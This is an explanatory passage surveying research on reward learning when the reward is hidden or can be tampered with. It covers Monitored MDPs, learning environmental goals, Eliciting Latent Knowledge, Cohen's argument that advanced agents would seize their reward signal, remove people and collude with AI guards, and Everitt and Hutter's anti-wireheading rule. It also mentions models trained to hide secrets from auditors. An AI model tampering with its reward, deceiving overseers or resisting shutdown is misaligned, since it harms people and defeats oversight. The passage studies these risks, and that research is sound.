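The restriction is also weaker than it first appears, because it counts experiments the agent could do, not only those it will do. For example, Alice could fly to Africa and visit the people she hopes to help. A new action or sensor can expand what an agent can learn to value.

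The restriction matters most where people think that two situations could differ in value without differing in any observable way. Philosophers have imagined a creature that behaves exactly as if it were in pain but feels nothing. If such a creature is possible, somebody might reasonably want to relieve a suffering animal and be indifferent to its unfeeling double. No instrumental reward can express this preference, because every experiment on the two would have the same results. This limitation does not matter to people who think such a double is impossible.

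### When a monitor hides the reward

Another approach is to define the reward over ordinary states, even where nothing will ever reveal it, and to study what the agent can learn in each case. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot whose owner praises it for washing dishes and scolds it for spilling water. When the owner is out, the robot hears neither praise nor scolding, but it should not conclude that spilling water no longer matters.

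A Monitored MDP has two parts, each with its own states and actions. The environment generates a reward at every step, as in an ordinary MDP. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward or only a blank, written ⊥. The agent sees the states of both parts and acts on both, for instance by washing a dish and asking for feedback. The monitor also generates its own reward, typically a small penalty for asking. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of the two rewards over time, including environment rewards it doesn't see.

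In this framework the monitor can't affect the environment's reward, so spilled water is equally bad whether or not anyone is watching. The designers build this assumption into the problem. An agent that treated the owner's presence as one more feature of the world would have no reason to make it.

Parisi and colleagues use three locations, A, B and C, to show how counting a blank as a reward of 0 can mislead an agent. Moving from B to C and back gives rewards that add up to 0. Moving from B to A and back gives −10 on one leg and 2 on the other, for a total of −8. The agent can receive feedback without a penalty, but it can also decline it. If it counts a blank as 0, it will decline feedback on the −10 leg and accept it on the other, so the round trip to A will appear to give a total of 2. In effect, this agent maximises the rewards it sees, and it avoids bad news much as an observation-only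 agent does by covering a lens.

They then compared five versions of Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each state. The agent moved around a grid of nine cells and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In the "simple" task, it could give up 0.2 at any step to see its reward. The "penalty" task added cells with a reward of −10. In the "button" task, the agent couldn't ask to see its reward. It had to walk to a button to switch the monitor on or off, and it lost 0.2 at every step while the monitor was on. Each version had 10,000 steps to learn, and Parisi and colleagues repeated the test 100 times.

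| What the agent does with a blank | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Learns nothing from that step | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Keeps separate values for environment and monitor, and maximises their sum | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Keeps separate values, and puts the environment first | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Fills in the average reward it has seen for that action in that cell | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

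The agents that treated missing rewards as 0 walked over the penalty cells without asking for feedback. Those that ignored missing rewards kept asking for feedback, even though asking reduced their reward, because they had learned the value of actions only when they could see the reward. In the button task, these agents moved at random whenever the monitor was off. An agent that puts the environment first also fails in that task, because it never makes the detour to switch the monitor off.

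Filling in the average reward works because the agent can use what it learned under supervision when it is unsupervised. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy if the numbers of states and actions are finite and three other conditions hold. The agent must be able to reach any combination of environment and monitor states from any other, every environment reward must be visible in some circumstances, and the monitor must show either the true reward or a blank. The method is still slower than learning with every reward visible. When rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast.

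### Solvable, unsolvable and hopeless cases

The second of these conditions often fails. A house may have a room without sensors, or an owner who is never home in the evening. To classify such cases, Parisi and colleagues call two Monitored MDPs indistinguishable if they have the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards, and if every policy is equally likely in both to produce any given record of what the agent can see. Two such MDPs can differ only in rewards that the agent never sees.

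A problem is solvable if at least one policy is optimal in every problem indistinguishable from it. Otherwise, it is unsolvable. In a solvable problem, the agent may not be able to learn everything, but it can choose well without the missing facts. For an example of an unsolvable problem, suppose one cell of a grid always returns a blank. The agent should visit the cell if its true reward is +1 and stay away if it is −1, but it can't learn which from what it sees. A hopeless problem is an unsolvable one that the agent can't distinguish from any other problem with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor rewards. This happens if the monitor returns only blanks, as with the hidden coin.

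An agent can still learn something useful in most unsolvable problems. For example, the agent with one blank cell can learn to reach a visible goal by another route. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) develops a criterion for these cases that the 2024 paper proposed. The agent assumes that every reward it can never observe has the lowest possible value, and follows the policy that would be best if this were true. Kazemipour and colleagues call this policy minimax-optimal. In a solvable problem, it is the optimal policy.

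One of their illustrations has three paths. The agent learns that the path on the right leads to a snake and the one straight ahead leads to gold bars. The path on the left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. Under the minimax criterion it takes the gold, even if the treasure is really there. An agent that maximised expected utility would ask how likely the treasure is. If the chest is worth 1, the gold 0.1 and the snake −10, it would go left when

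p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−10) > 0.1

which holds when p is above about 0.92. The minimax agent doesn't use p at all. This protects it from an unfounded prior, but it also wastes a well-founded one. And for the hidden coin the criterion gives no guidance, because it assigns the lowest reward to both calls.

### Learning which rewards will stay hidden

An agent that assumes the worst too early may never discover that a reward was observable. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore switches between two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, the agent assigns the lowest possible reward to anything whose reward it has never seen. It assigns everything else its estimated value plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience with it. In an "observe" episode, the agent sets the task aside and tries to see rewards it hasn't yet seen.

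The drive to observe has to fade, or the agent would keep trying to see what nobody can show it. If it has tried an action n times and never seen the reward, the algorithm assumes that the chance of seeing it on the next attempt could be as high as

1 − e^(−β/n)

where β is a constant that sets how cautious the estimate is. With β = 3, this is 0.26 after 10 failures and 0.03 after 100. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, so the agent spends an ever smaller share of its time on them.

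Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy is close to minimax-optimal on all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance that the monitor shows a reward, so halving ρ doubles the limit. They also show that no algorithm could improve much on this dependence on ρ.

The researchers compared Monitored MBIE-EB with Directed-E², which had been the best method for these problems. One test was a grid called Bottleneck, with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and several cells whose rewards were always hidden. A button switched the monitor on, and each step with it on gave a reward of −0.2. Over 30 runs, Monitored MBIE-EB learned the minimax-optimal policy, even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time. Directed-E² kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards because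 it never revised its random initial estimate of their value. When Monitored MBIE-EB was given a model of the 5% monitor in advance, it needed about 30% fewer steps. On 48 benchmarks from earlier work, it did better than Directed-E² on 43 and about as well on the other five.

The Bottleneck result depends partly on the grid's design, because the hidden cells really were worth −10. The pessimistic assumption was therefore correct, and the minimax policy was also the best one. The experiment shows that the algorithm can act on pessimism, but it doesn't measure how much reward the agent loses by being pessimistic when the hidden rewards are good. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that Directed-E² would eventually reach the same policy if it began with pessimistic guesses, although it still learned more slowly than their algorithm.

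### Watering plants that nobody checks

Suppose a robot can go behind the shed and see the plant, but no monitor ever shows it a reward for anything it does there. The minimax criterion is pessimistic, so it assigns the lowest possible reward to every action behind the shed, including watering. The robot will stay away, and the plant will get no more water than it would from an agent that cared only about its camera.

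People would handle this by assuming that plants need water on both sides of a shed. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tests whether a neural network can do the same. A simulated robot looks after eight plants on a grid of 100 cells. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for watering the floor. One network learns to predict these rewards from those the robot has seen, and a second uses the predictions to learn what to do. The task has more than 10¹⁸ possible states, too many for a table of averages.

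In the first test, the robot could ask to see its reward, at a penalty of 0.2. With the reward network, it soon learned to water properly and stopped asking. A robot that counted unseen rewards as 0 asked all the time, and one that ignored them asked whenever it watered a plant.

In the second test, the monitor showed rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because the robot's observations would be the same if the plants on the right were better left dry. But the robot watered the plants in both halves and earned nearly as much on the right as on the left. The network extended the pattern from the left half to the right without observing whether it held there, and this worked because the researchers had designed the room so that the pattern continued.

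Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put four cacti in the unmonitored half and none in the monitored half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1. The robot could distinguish cacti from the other plants, but it watered them about as often as the others.

To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree about familiar plants and disagree about strange ones. A "5-of-10" policy draws ten networks at a time and improves its average result on the five that rate it worst. A "1-of-10" policy uses only the one that rates it worst. In this test the robot could learn about cacti in the monitored half, and the unmonitored half also contained new kinds of plant. The robot recognised each kind by a three-digit code, 110 for ordinary plants and 011 for cacti.

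| Plant | Waterings per episode, one reward network | 5-of-10, relative to one network | 1-of-10, relative to one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | × 1.30 | × 1.29 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | × 1.17 | × 1.16 |
| New, code 100 | 4.01 | × 0.20 | × 0.19 |
| New, code 111 | 0.10 | × 0.56 | × 0.41 |
| New, code 010 | 0.01 | × 0.27 | × 0.25 |

No policy watered the two other new kinds. With one reward network, the robot watered plant 100 about as often as the ordinary plants, perhaps because that plant's code is the reverse of the cactus code. The average for plant 100 was 4.01, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. The cautious policies cut this watering by about four fifths and still watered the ordinary plants more than the one-network policy did. Almost all of the change came from switching to the 5-of-10 policy, and the stricter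 policy added little.

Less watering is an improvement only if the new plants don't need water, and the robot cannot find out whether they do. The method also relies on the networks disagreeing. If all 500 had learned to treat a cactus as an ordinary plant, even the worst of them would have recommended watering it.

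## How can an agent be taught to value a thing and not its appearance?

Mohammedalamen and Bowling could reward their robot correctly because they had written the simulation and knew the true condition of every plant. Designers in the real world usually have only photographs, instrument readings and their own ratings, all of which reach the agent as observations. They want the agent to value living plants, but they can only give it examples of appearances. In their 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Jessica Taylor and colleagues asked how to train a system to pursue goals defined by the state of its environment when its training data are sensory. They called this the problem of "environmental goals".

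### Teaching a system what a bridge is

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski compares three ways to train a system to build bridges. The simplest is to train a classifier to tell videos of successful bridge-building from videos of other things. The agent then acts to get a high score from the classifier, which it could do by playing a video in front of its camera. The designers could add examples of this trick, labelled as failures, but as with the taped photograph, they would have to anticipate every other trick too. The rest of the system would also keep learning while the classifier stayed the same. Demski compares this to punishing a reinforcement learner for interfering with its reward circuits, which deters only the kinds of interference that somebody foresaw.

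"Model-utility learning" applies the classifier to a world model instead. The system first learns to predict its observations, without any goal. It then infers what was physically happening in each labelled example and learns to classify the inferred situations. If somebody shows it a television playing a bridge video, its model contains a television and no bridge. We might therefore expect it to reject a new trick, such as a painted backdrop, because its model would contain no bridge there either. This resembles Hibbard's proposal, except that the system learns its utility function from examples, so the designers don't have to write it by hand.

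### Why more labels don't help

The bridges in the training examples have something else in common, which is that people labelled them as bridges. The system therefore has at least two hypotheses about what it should value:

- "Bridge": a bridge is standing.
- "Label": this system's training records contain the situation, with the label "bridge".

"Label" and "bridge" both describe the physical world, since labels are stored on a physical computer. But "label" fits every training example by definition, including those that people labelled incorrectly, which "bridge" does not fit.

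Negative examples can't separate the two hypotheses. If the designers show the system a fake bridge and label it "not a bridge", both hypotheses fit that label. To separate them, the designers would need a real bridge that was not labelled as one, but then the label they gave it would be evidence against the "bridge" hypothesis. Demski argues that nobody can label the same example as both positive and negative.

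Extra data can even make things worse. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get ten wrong. If "bridge" allows for a 1% error rate, it gives the actual labels a probability of

0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁸¹

while "label" gives them a probability of 1. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of length, "label" wins unless its description is more than 81 bits longer. With 10,000 examples and the same error rate, it would have to be about 808 bits longer. If people made no mistakes, the two hypotheses would fit equally well however many examples there were, and only the prior would favour one over the other.

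An agent that took "label" literally would have nothing to do, because it can't change which situations people have already labelled. But a slightly broader hypothesis, which includes situations added to the records later, fits the examples just as well and gives the agent a reason to influence the labelling. A commenter on Demski's post worried that such an agent would create images designed to exploit weaknesses in the human brain. Another asked whether this was just overfitting, like a system that learns the piano in a green room and concludes that the room must be green. A teacher can rule out that conclusion by moving the piano to another room, but can't remove the label in the same way, because every labelled example has one.

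### Asking people to judge the hypotheses

Demski's other approach, "human hypothesis evaluation", has people give feedback on the hypotheses. For instance, they could classify bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. A bridge in an uninhabited world is still a bridge, so their answers would count against the "label" hypothesis. But the hypothesis "whatever these people would call a bridge" would still fit their answers, and it includes things that would fool them.

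Demski wasn't sure exactly how this method should work. It also requires the system to explain its learned model in terms people understand, which he considers another difficult problem. He compares it to an "approval-directed" agent, which seeks human approval for each action rather than planning to maximise approval overall. Both approaches leave more of the work to people and depend on a learned model of human judgement that may be wrong.

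Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu studied a closely related problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined a vault containing a diamond, and an AI that predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing picture, the AI's internal state may represent the theft even though the footage looks normal. The designers could train a "reporter" to answer questions using that internal state. But the reporter might learn to give the answers that a person watching the footage would give, which match the true answers on every example that people can label correctly. Some recent work studies simpler versions in language models. In 2025, for example, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it, and found techniques that helped an auditor guess the secret.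 They could check the guesses because they had chosen the secrets. The 2021 problem includes cases that no person can check, and as of 2026 it has no generally accepted solution.

*Half-baked idea*, an informal proposal posted online, tries to avoid labels. In its example, an AI watches a room full of animals through a camera. The designers list properties of the moving images, such as their speeds and sizes, and the AI looks for a world model containing objects with these properties. The images on the screen have them too, so the AI is told to prefer the model with the most such objects, on the assumption that many more animals exist than appear on camera. The proposal needs a limit on the model's complexity to stop the AI from inventing any number of animals, but it doesn't provide one. A commenter objected that the AI might also match the properties to cells or atoms, and that the method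 leaves too much work to the designers.

### The magic box

Demski's labels are records of past judgements, but a reinforcement learner keeps receiving information about its goal while it acts. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that such an agent can never separate the message from what the message is about. If we send a large reward because we like something in the world, the agent may conclude that we liked the sending of the reward instead, and no observation can refute this.

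In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number correctly measures how good the world is, so a badly chosen measure isn't a concern. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. Two models explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward is the number on the box in the "distal" model and the number the camera records in the "proximal" model.

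The agent can test the models by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, because the program passes on whatever the camera records. This refutes the distal model, which the designers wanted the agent to learn. The agent's conclusion about where its rewards come from is correct, so better reasoning wouldn't lead it to the intended goal.

Cohen describes six assumptions behind the argument that a very advanced agent would act on this discovery.

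| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Systems that do one narrow task without needing to work out their goal |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents specially designed to plan differently |
| It doesn't begin with a very strong bias towards the distal model | A chess program, for which the proximal model would have to include a computer on Earth |
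| Experiments are cheap | Agents that care only about their next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it lasting control of the signal | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one whenever winning is possible | Cohen thinks this is fairly clear |

A simple calculation shows how several of these assumptions work together. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability q and will act for T steps. Honest work earns r per step under either model. A test takes one step and earns nothing, but if the proximal model is right, the agent can then collect 1 per step by controlling the camera's view. The expected totals are

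with a test: (T − 1) · [q · 1 + (1 − q) · r]

without a test: T · r

so testing is better when

q > r / [(1 − r)(T − 1)]

If r is 0.7, an agent with five steps left should test only if q is above 0.58. With a million steps left, it should test if q is above roughly two in a million. A chess program that gave the proximal model a probability of one in a billion would need more than two billion steps to make the test worthwhile.

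The argument depends mostly on the assumption about bias. A capable agent acting in the world normally has a long horizon and can experiment easily, and the last two assumptions mainly determine how much the agent can do once it wants to control the signal. If an agent were convinced of the distal model from the start, it would never run the test, and it would try to raise the number on the box by improving the world.

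Designers might create such a bias by sometimes covering the camera themselves and pressing a button to cancel the reward. The proximal model would then need an exception for times when the button is pressed, while the distal model would stay the same. Cohen suggests that enough exceptions might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like somebody to investigate this. However, the agent could replace all the exceptions with the simpler hypothesis that it should maximise whatever number finally reaches its learning program.

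### What the agent would do with the signal

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that might glue a photograph of a smiling person over its camera lens to get rewards, and then remove anybody who might take the photograph down. Cohen argues that the agent would keep looking for small improvements in security. It would build a defence against comets if that raised its chance of a million years of perfect reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, because it places no value on the energy this would use, which people need for things like growing food.

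Cohen doesn't expect an agent to seize its reward signal before it can keep control of it, since people would notice and switch the agent off. He also doubts that we could use other advanced AIs as guards. If they learned their goals from rewards too, the agent could offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. We might reward a guard for stopping the agent, but he thinks this would be unstable because either side could gain a small advantage and build on it. His argument about guards relies on the same assumptions as his argument about the agent, so it wouldn't apply to a guard with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended.

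### Do trained systems care about reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, rejects the idea that a capable system trained with rewards will probably have reward as its main goal. In the kind of training he discusses, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin has probably been processing information about rubbish and bins, so it develops habits concerned with those things. If it later discovers a button that triggers its rewards, it has no obvious reason to press the button. Doing so would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, which a robot that cares about rubbish might want to avoid.

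Training selects for systems that get high rewards, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training example is the only red object, a system that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who try to maximise it. Turner later limited the essay's argument to a class of training methods called model-free policy gradients. He also makes an exception for AIXI, but he doubts that real systems approach AIXI as they become more capable.

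In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen responds with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. In each game, it can learn what counts as success only from observations such as the score. The agent can tamper with the score whether or not we call it a reward. Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor comparison because it is slow and can select only on what happens in real lives. Human desires haven't had time to adapt to sperm banks, but a training algorithm with a model of the world could test a system in imagined situations before they happened.

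Turner accepts part of this. He writes that if a system trains on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets, all of them may reinforce thinking about reward, while only the relevant task reinforces a task-specific skill. This is close to Cohen's video-game case. But Turner expects other goals to form first and resist replacement, whereas Cohen expects better training algorithms to discard policies that earn less reward. Their disagreement depends largely on facts about training, so the magic box and rubbish robot examples can't settle it.

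### Limiting what tampering can achieve

Designers could try to break one of Cohen's assumptions, but inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a person's goal from their behaviour, may not do so. From a recording of what the person did, the agent might infer that the person wanted to help somebody, or that the purpose was to get human-like actions into the recording. Cohen thinks the agent may be less inclined to believe the second, proximal explanation than its equivalent in the magic-box case, but that the problem is otherwise much the same.

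Another approach is to build a myopic agent, which cares only about rewards in the near future, such as the next hour. It would be hard to take over the world in that time. But if a physical clock determines when the hour ends, the agent might gain by breaking the clock, so the designers need to ask how long that would take.

Cohen and Hutter, with Badri Vellambi, combined myopia with isolation in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). Their agent is sealed in a room with a human operator, who can ask it questions and reward its answers. It tries to maximize only the rewards that arrive before the operator leaves, although it can learn from all its earlier sessions. Anything it manipulated the operator into doing outside would therefore happen too late to increase those rewards.

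The agent also has to believe that a session's rewards don't depend on outside events that its actions in that session caused. The paper calls a world model "benign" if, roughly, it represents rewards this way. The agent penalises models that use a lot of memory, and the argument assumes that accurate models which aren't benign need more memory than the true one. If the penalty is extreme enough, the agent will probably end up using a benign model. The agent may still flatter the operator or give answers that only seem true. Cohen accepts this because he thinks designers could safely experiment with such an agent until it became useful.

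A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the plausible world model that predicts the worst outcome for it. If nobody has ever covered the camera, at least one model will probably predict that covering it leads to a low reward, so the agent leaves the camera alone. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act. Over time it learns which of the mentor's actions are safe, and Cohen says it will eventually do at least as well as the mentor.

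Cohen most wants developers to use imitation learning, in which a system predicts what a person would do and does the same. He argues that a good imitator wouldn't take over the world, because no person ever has. But it would struggle to outperform the people it copies. Quantilization is meant to improve on this by imitating a person's better performances, such as the best 10% by reward.

An imperfect imitator makes strict quantilization dangerous. Suppose the imitator can't rule out that a person would take some disastrous but highly rewarded action, and gives it a probability of one in a million. A system that picks from the best 10% of predicted behaviour will rarely choose that action, but one that picks from the best trillionth will choose it every time, because the action is a million times more probable than that entire range. As a remedy, Cohen suggests an imitator that acts only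 when it is confident about what a person would do, and otherwise asks for another demonstration.

### Rewards as evidence

These methods limit what an agent can gain from tampering, but they don't give it a goal beyond the signal. Value reinforcement learning, which Everitt and Hutter introduced in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tries to give it one. In their set-up, a judge sees the true state of the world, s, and issues a reward equal to that state's utility. The agent sees a reward r, which will differ from the judge's if the agent has tampered with its sensor. The agent assigns a probability C(u) to each candidate utility function u and treats r as evidence about which is correct.

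This is not enough to prevent wireheading. Suppose a chess-playing agent is two-thirds confident that losing is worth −1 and gives a probability of one third to a rival view on which losing is worth 1. Both candidates give a neutral position a value of 0. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to show a reward of 1, only the rival view fits the evidence. The agent can predict that it will then value the loss at 1, so it prefers this plan to a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind always chooses as an ordinary reward maximiser would, because

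Σᵤ C(u | s, r) · u(s) = r

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes a similar danger for agents that learn their reward function from human feedback while trying to maximise it.

Everitt and Hutter's solution compares two predictions of the reward. The agent's world model takes account of tampering and gives each reward a probability B(r | s). The candidate utility functions give it a probability C(r | s), which is the combined probability of all the candidates that value s at r. The agent may take an action only if, for every state that could result and every possible reward,

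B(r | s) = C(r | s)

In the chess example, the agent's world model assigns probability 1 to the tampered sensor showing 1, but the candidates give that reward a probability of only one third, so the rule forbids the plan. The rule allows the agent to lose with an intact sensor, but this has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The rule works because an agent that obeys it can't expect its own actions to shift its beliefs about utility in a particular direction, just as an agent that looks honestly at its plant can't expect, on average, to become more confident that the plant is alive. For permitted actions, the expected value simplifies to

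V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

where the sum is over all states and candidate functions. The reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by inflating it, although it can still learn from the rewards it sees.

Everitt and Hutter tested this in a simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five world conditions with one of four sensor conditions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor showed the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the rule limited the other agent to states with an accurate sensor.

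### What the rule presupposes

The designers must ensure that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is intact. They can estimate C(u) from a few states that they know are free of tampering. Two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation, which had ten candidate functions and seven possible rewards, but Everitt and Hutter left open how well this would work with a much larger set of candidates. The agent also needs at least one permitted action. Their proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they left longer sequences for later work.

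Even then, the agent can still tamper with its sensor, though the rule removes its motive to do so. Suppose the chess agent gives its two candidates equal probabilities, and an action would swap the sensor's readings of 1 and −1. Both rewards are still equally likely after a loss, so the rule permits the action. If the agent took it and then lost, the swapped reading would lead it to favor the wrong candidate. Everitt and Hutter assume that agents tamper only on purpose, which makes this mistake unlikely because the agent would gain nothing from it.

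A more serious problem is that one candidate utility function might assign value to the observed reward itself. Like Cohen's proximal model, this candidate fits the evidence whether or not the agent has tampered. Everitt and Hutter can exclude it by allowing only utility functions that don't depend on the sensor's condition. But if the agent's world model is a neural network, the designers may not know which part represents the sensor. Everitt and Hutter hope that such candidates might have a low enough prior probability to do no harm.

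They also sketch a class of functions that divides the agent's representation of the world into small patches, scores each patch by the same rule, and adds up the scores. If the sensor occupies ten patches out of a million and each patch scores between 0 and 1, tampering with the sensor can raise the total by at most about ten. That might not tempt an agent looking after a whole country's plants, but an agent looking after one plant that fills a single patch could still gain more from tampering with the sensor than from caring for the plant.

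## What happens to the utility function when the agent's world model changes?

A utility function that scores parts of an agent's world model works only while the model has those parts. An agent that keeps learning may adopt a model that describes the world in different terms, leaving its utility function with nothing to apply to. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model. It can predict more than before, but it no longer knows how to calculate its utility.

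An agent whose utility depends only on its observations avoids this problem because its camera produces the same kind of picture whatever theory it holds. AIXI, for example, can revise its beliefs about every law of nature and still read its reward. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, for which reward is only a proxy. Translating a utility function over the world into a function of the agent's history doesn't help either, because the translation has to be redone when the model has new states.

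### Matching a description to a learned model

Hibbard's agent has this problem from the start, because its designers write the utility function before the agent has learned any model. He therefore expresses the goal as a specification, which the agent later binds to a structure in its model. For example, its utility might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to find something in its model that matches "John Smith", and then something that matches his health. Hibbard suggests that a specification could include a name and address, a physical description, pictures and recordings. He leaves the matching to research on recognising people and objects.

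How much of this is necessary depends on what the designers know about the environment. If they know it completely, as in chess, they can program the model themselves and define utility in its terms. If they know something about it, as with the physical world, they can write specifications for things they expect the agent to find, such as people, businesses or pollution levels. If they know nothing about it, they can't define a model-based utility. Hibbard argues that a reward signal doesn't solve this last case, because designers who can rely on the environment to tell the agent accurately what to do already know a great deal about it.

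The agent may find no match, in which case it either fails or continues to learn in case one turns up. A specification can also have several matches. In Hibbard's example of guessing a hidden bit, the specification was "the environment variable that is not observed", which worked because there was only one such variable. With two hidden bits, it would have been ambiguous. Hibbard treats specifications as assumptions about the environment and expects the designers of advanced agents to make good ones, but he gives no rule for choosing between several matches.

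The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the agent's model contains two John Smiths. The first has a 0.9 chance of being healthy and the second, independently, has a 0.2 chance. A treatment would certainly make the second man healthy.

| What the agent values | Without treatment | With treatment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one John Smith is healthy | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Both are healthy | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
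| The average of the two | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The same treatment is worth nine times as much under one interpretation as under another. The binding may also change as the agent learns more, so an agent that has found only one John Smith could face this choice later.

### Translating between two models

Binding starts from a description outside any model, whereas de Blanc takes a utility function that designers have already defined on an old model, O₀, and looks for a systematic way to carry it over to a new one, O₁.

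Both models are POMDPs without rewards, and have finitely many states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of the observations in each state. The actions and observations are the same in both models. The translation is a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

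U₁(s) = Σₛ′ φ(s′ | s) · U₀(s′)

The map should depend only on the models' structure, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, the map should match them state for state, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so. De Blanc also uses a map in the other direction, written here as ψ, which need not exactly undo φ.

Good maps let either model simulate the other. We can take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The translated state should also lead to similar observations. De Blanc measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

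D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log [P(i) / Q(i)]

which is 0 if the prediction Q equals the true distribution P, and grows as Q gives less probability to what actually happens. He adds up the divergences for every starting state and chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The first two terms test how well the old model simulates the new one, and the other two test the reverse. The products read from right to left, so ψT₀ˣφ means translating, acting, and then translating back.

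### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the total. The search stopped at several local optima, where no small change reduces the total further. The table shows the best result of ten runs, with a column added for an agent that gave the four old locations utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

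| New location | Old location it maps to | Utility, right end only | Utility, further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

So the agent still goes to the right end, as de Blanc thought it should.

The translation loses a lot of information at the middle location. If the agent steps left from there, the new model gives location 2 a probability of 1, while the translated prediction gives 0.51 to location 1, 0.35 to location 2, and 0.13 to location 3. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is reasonably accurate for the old locations, which each have at least an 85% chance of being recovered, but the new middle location has only a 28% chance.

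### Where the translation is arbitrary

De Blanc mentions another possible answer, though he thinks it stretches plausibility a bit. Because the corridor is longer than the agent expected, the agent could stand one step short of the right end. That would be correct if its designers had wanted it three steps from the left end. In the old corridor, that place was also the right end, so we can't tell from the old utility function which one they meant. The map leads to the right end because it is based on comparing the models' predictions, and only the last location looks like a right end.

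The map can reverse an agent's preference between two states when its predictions don't distinguish them. Suppose an agent wants a coin under a cup to be heads up, nothing it can do or see depends on the coin, and its new model is identical to the old one. Mapping heads to heads and tails to tails gives a total mismatch of 0, but so does swapping them. The random starting point of the search could therefore determine whether the agent still wants heads. This ambiguity follows from the requirement that the names of the states make no difference.

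The total also counts every state equally, regardless of how often the agent visits it or how much the agent cares about it. Many unimportant states could therefore outweigh the few that matter for utility.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He left open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change, if the two models use time steps of different lengths, or if the models are continuous. He expected programmers to write the utility function for a model they understood and translate it to a family of other models before switching the agent on. The agent would then always have a utility function, as long as its later models belonged to that family.

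### Valuing the happiness of ghosts

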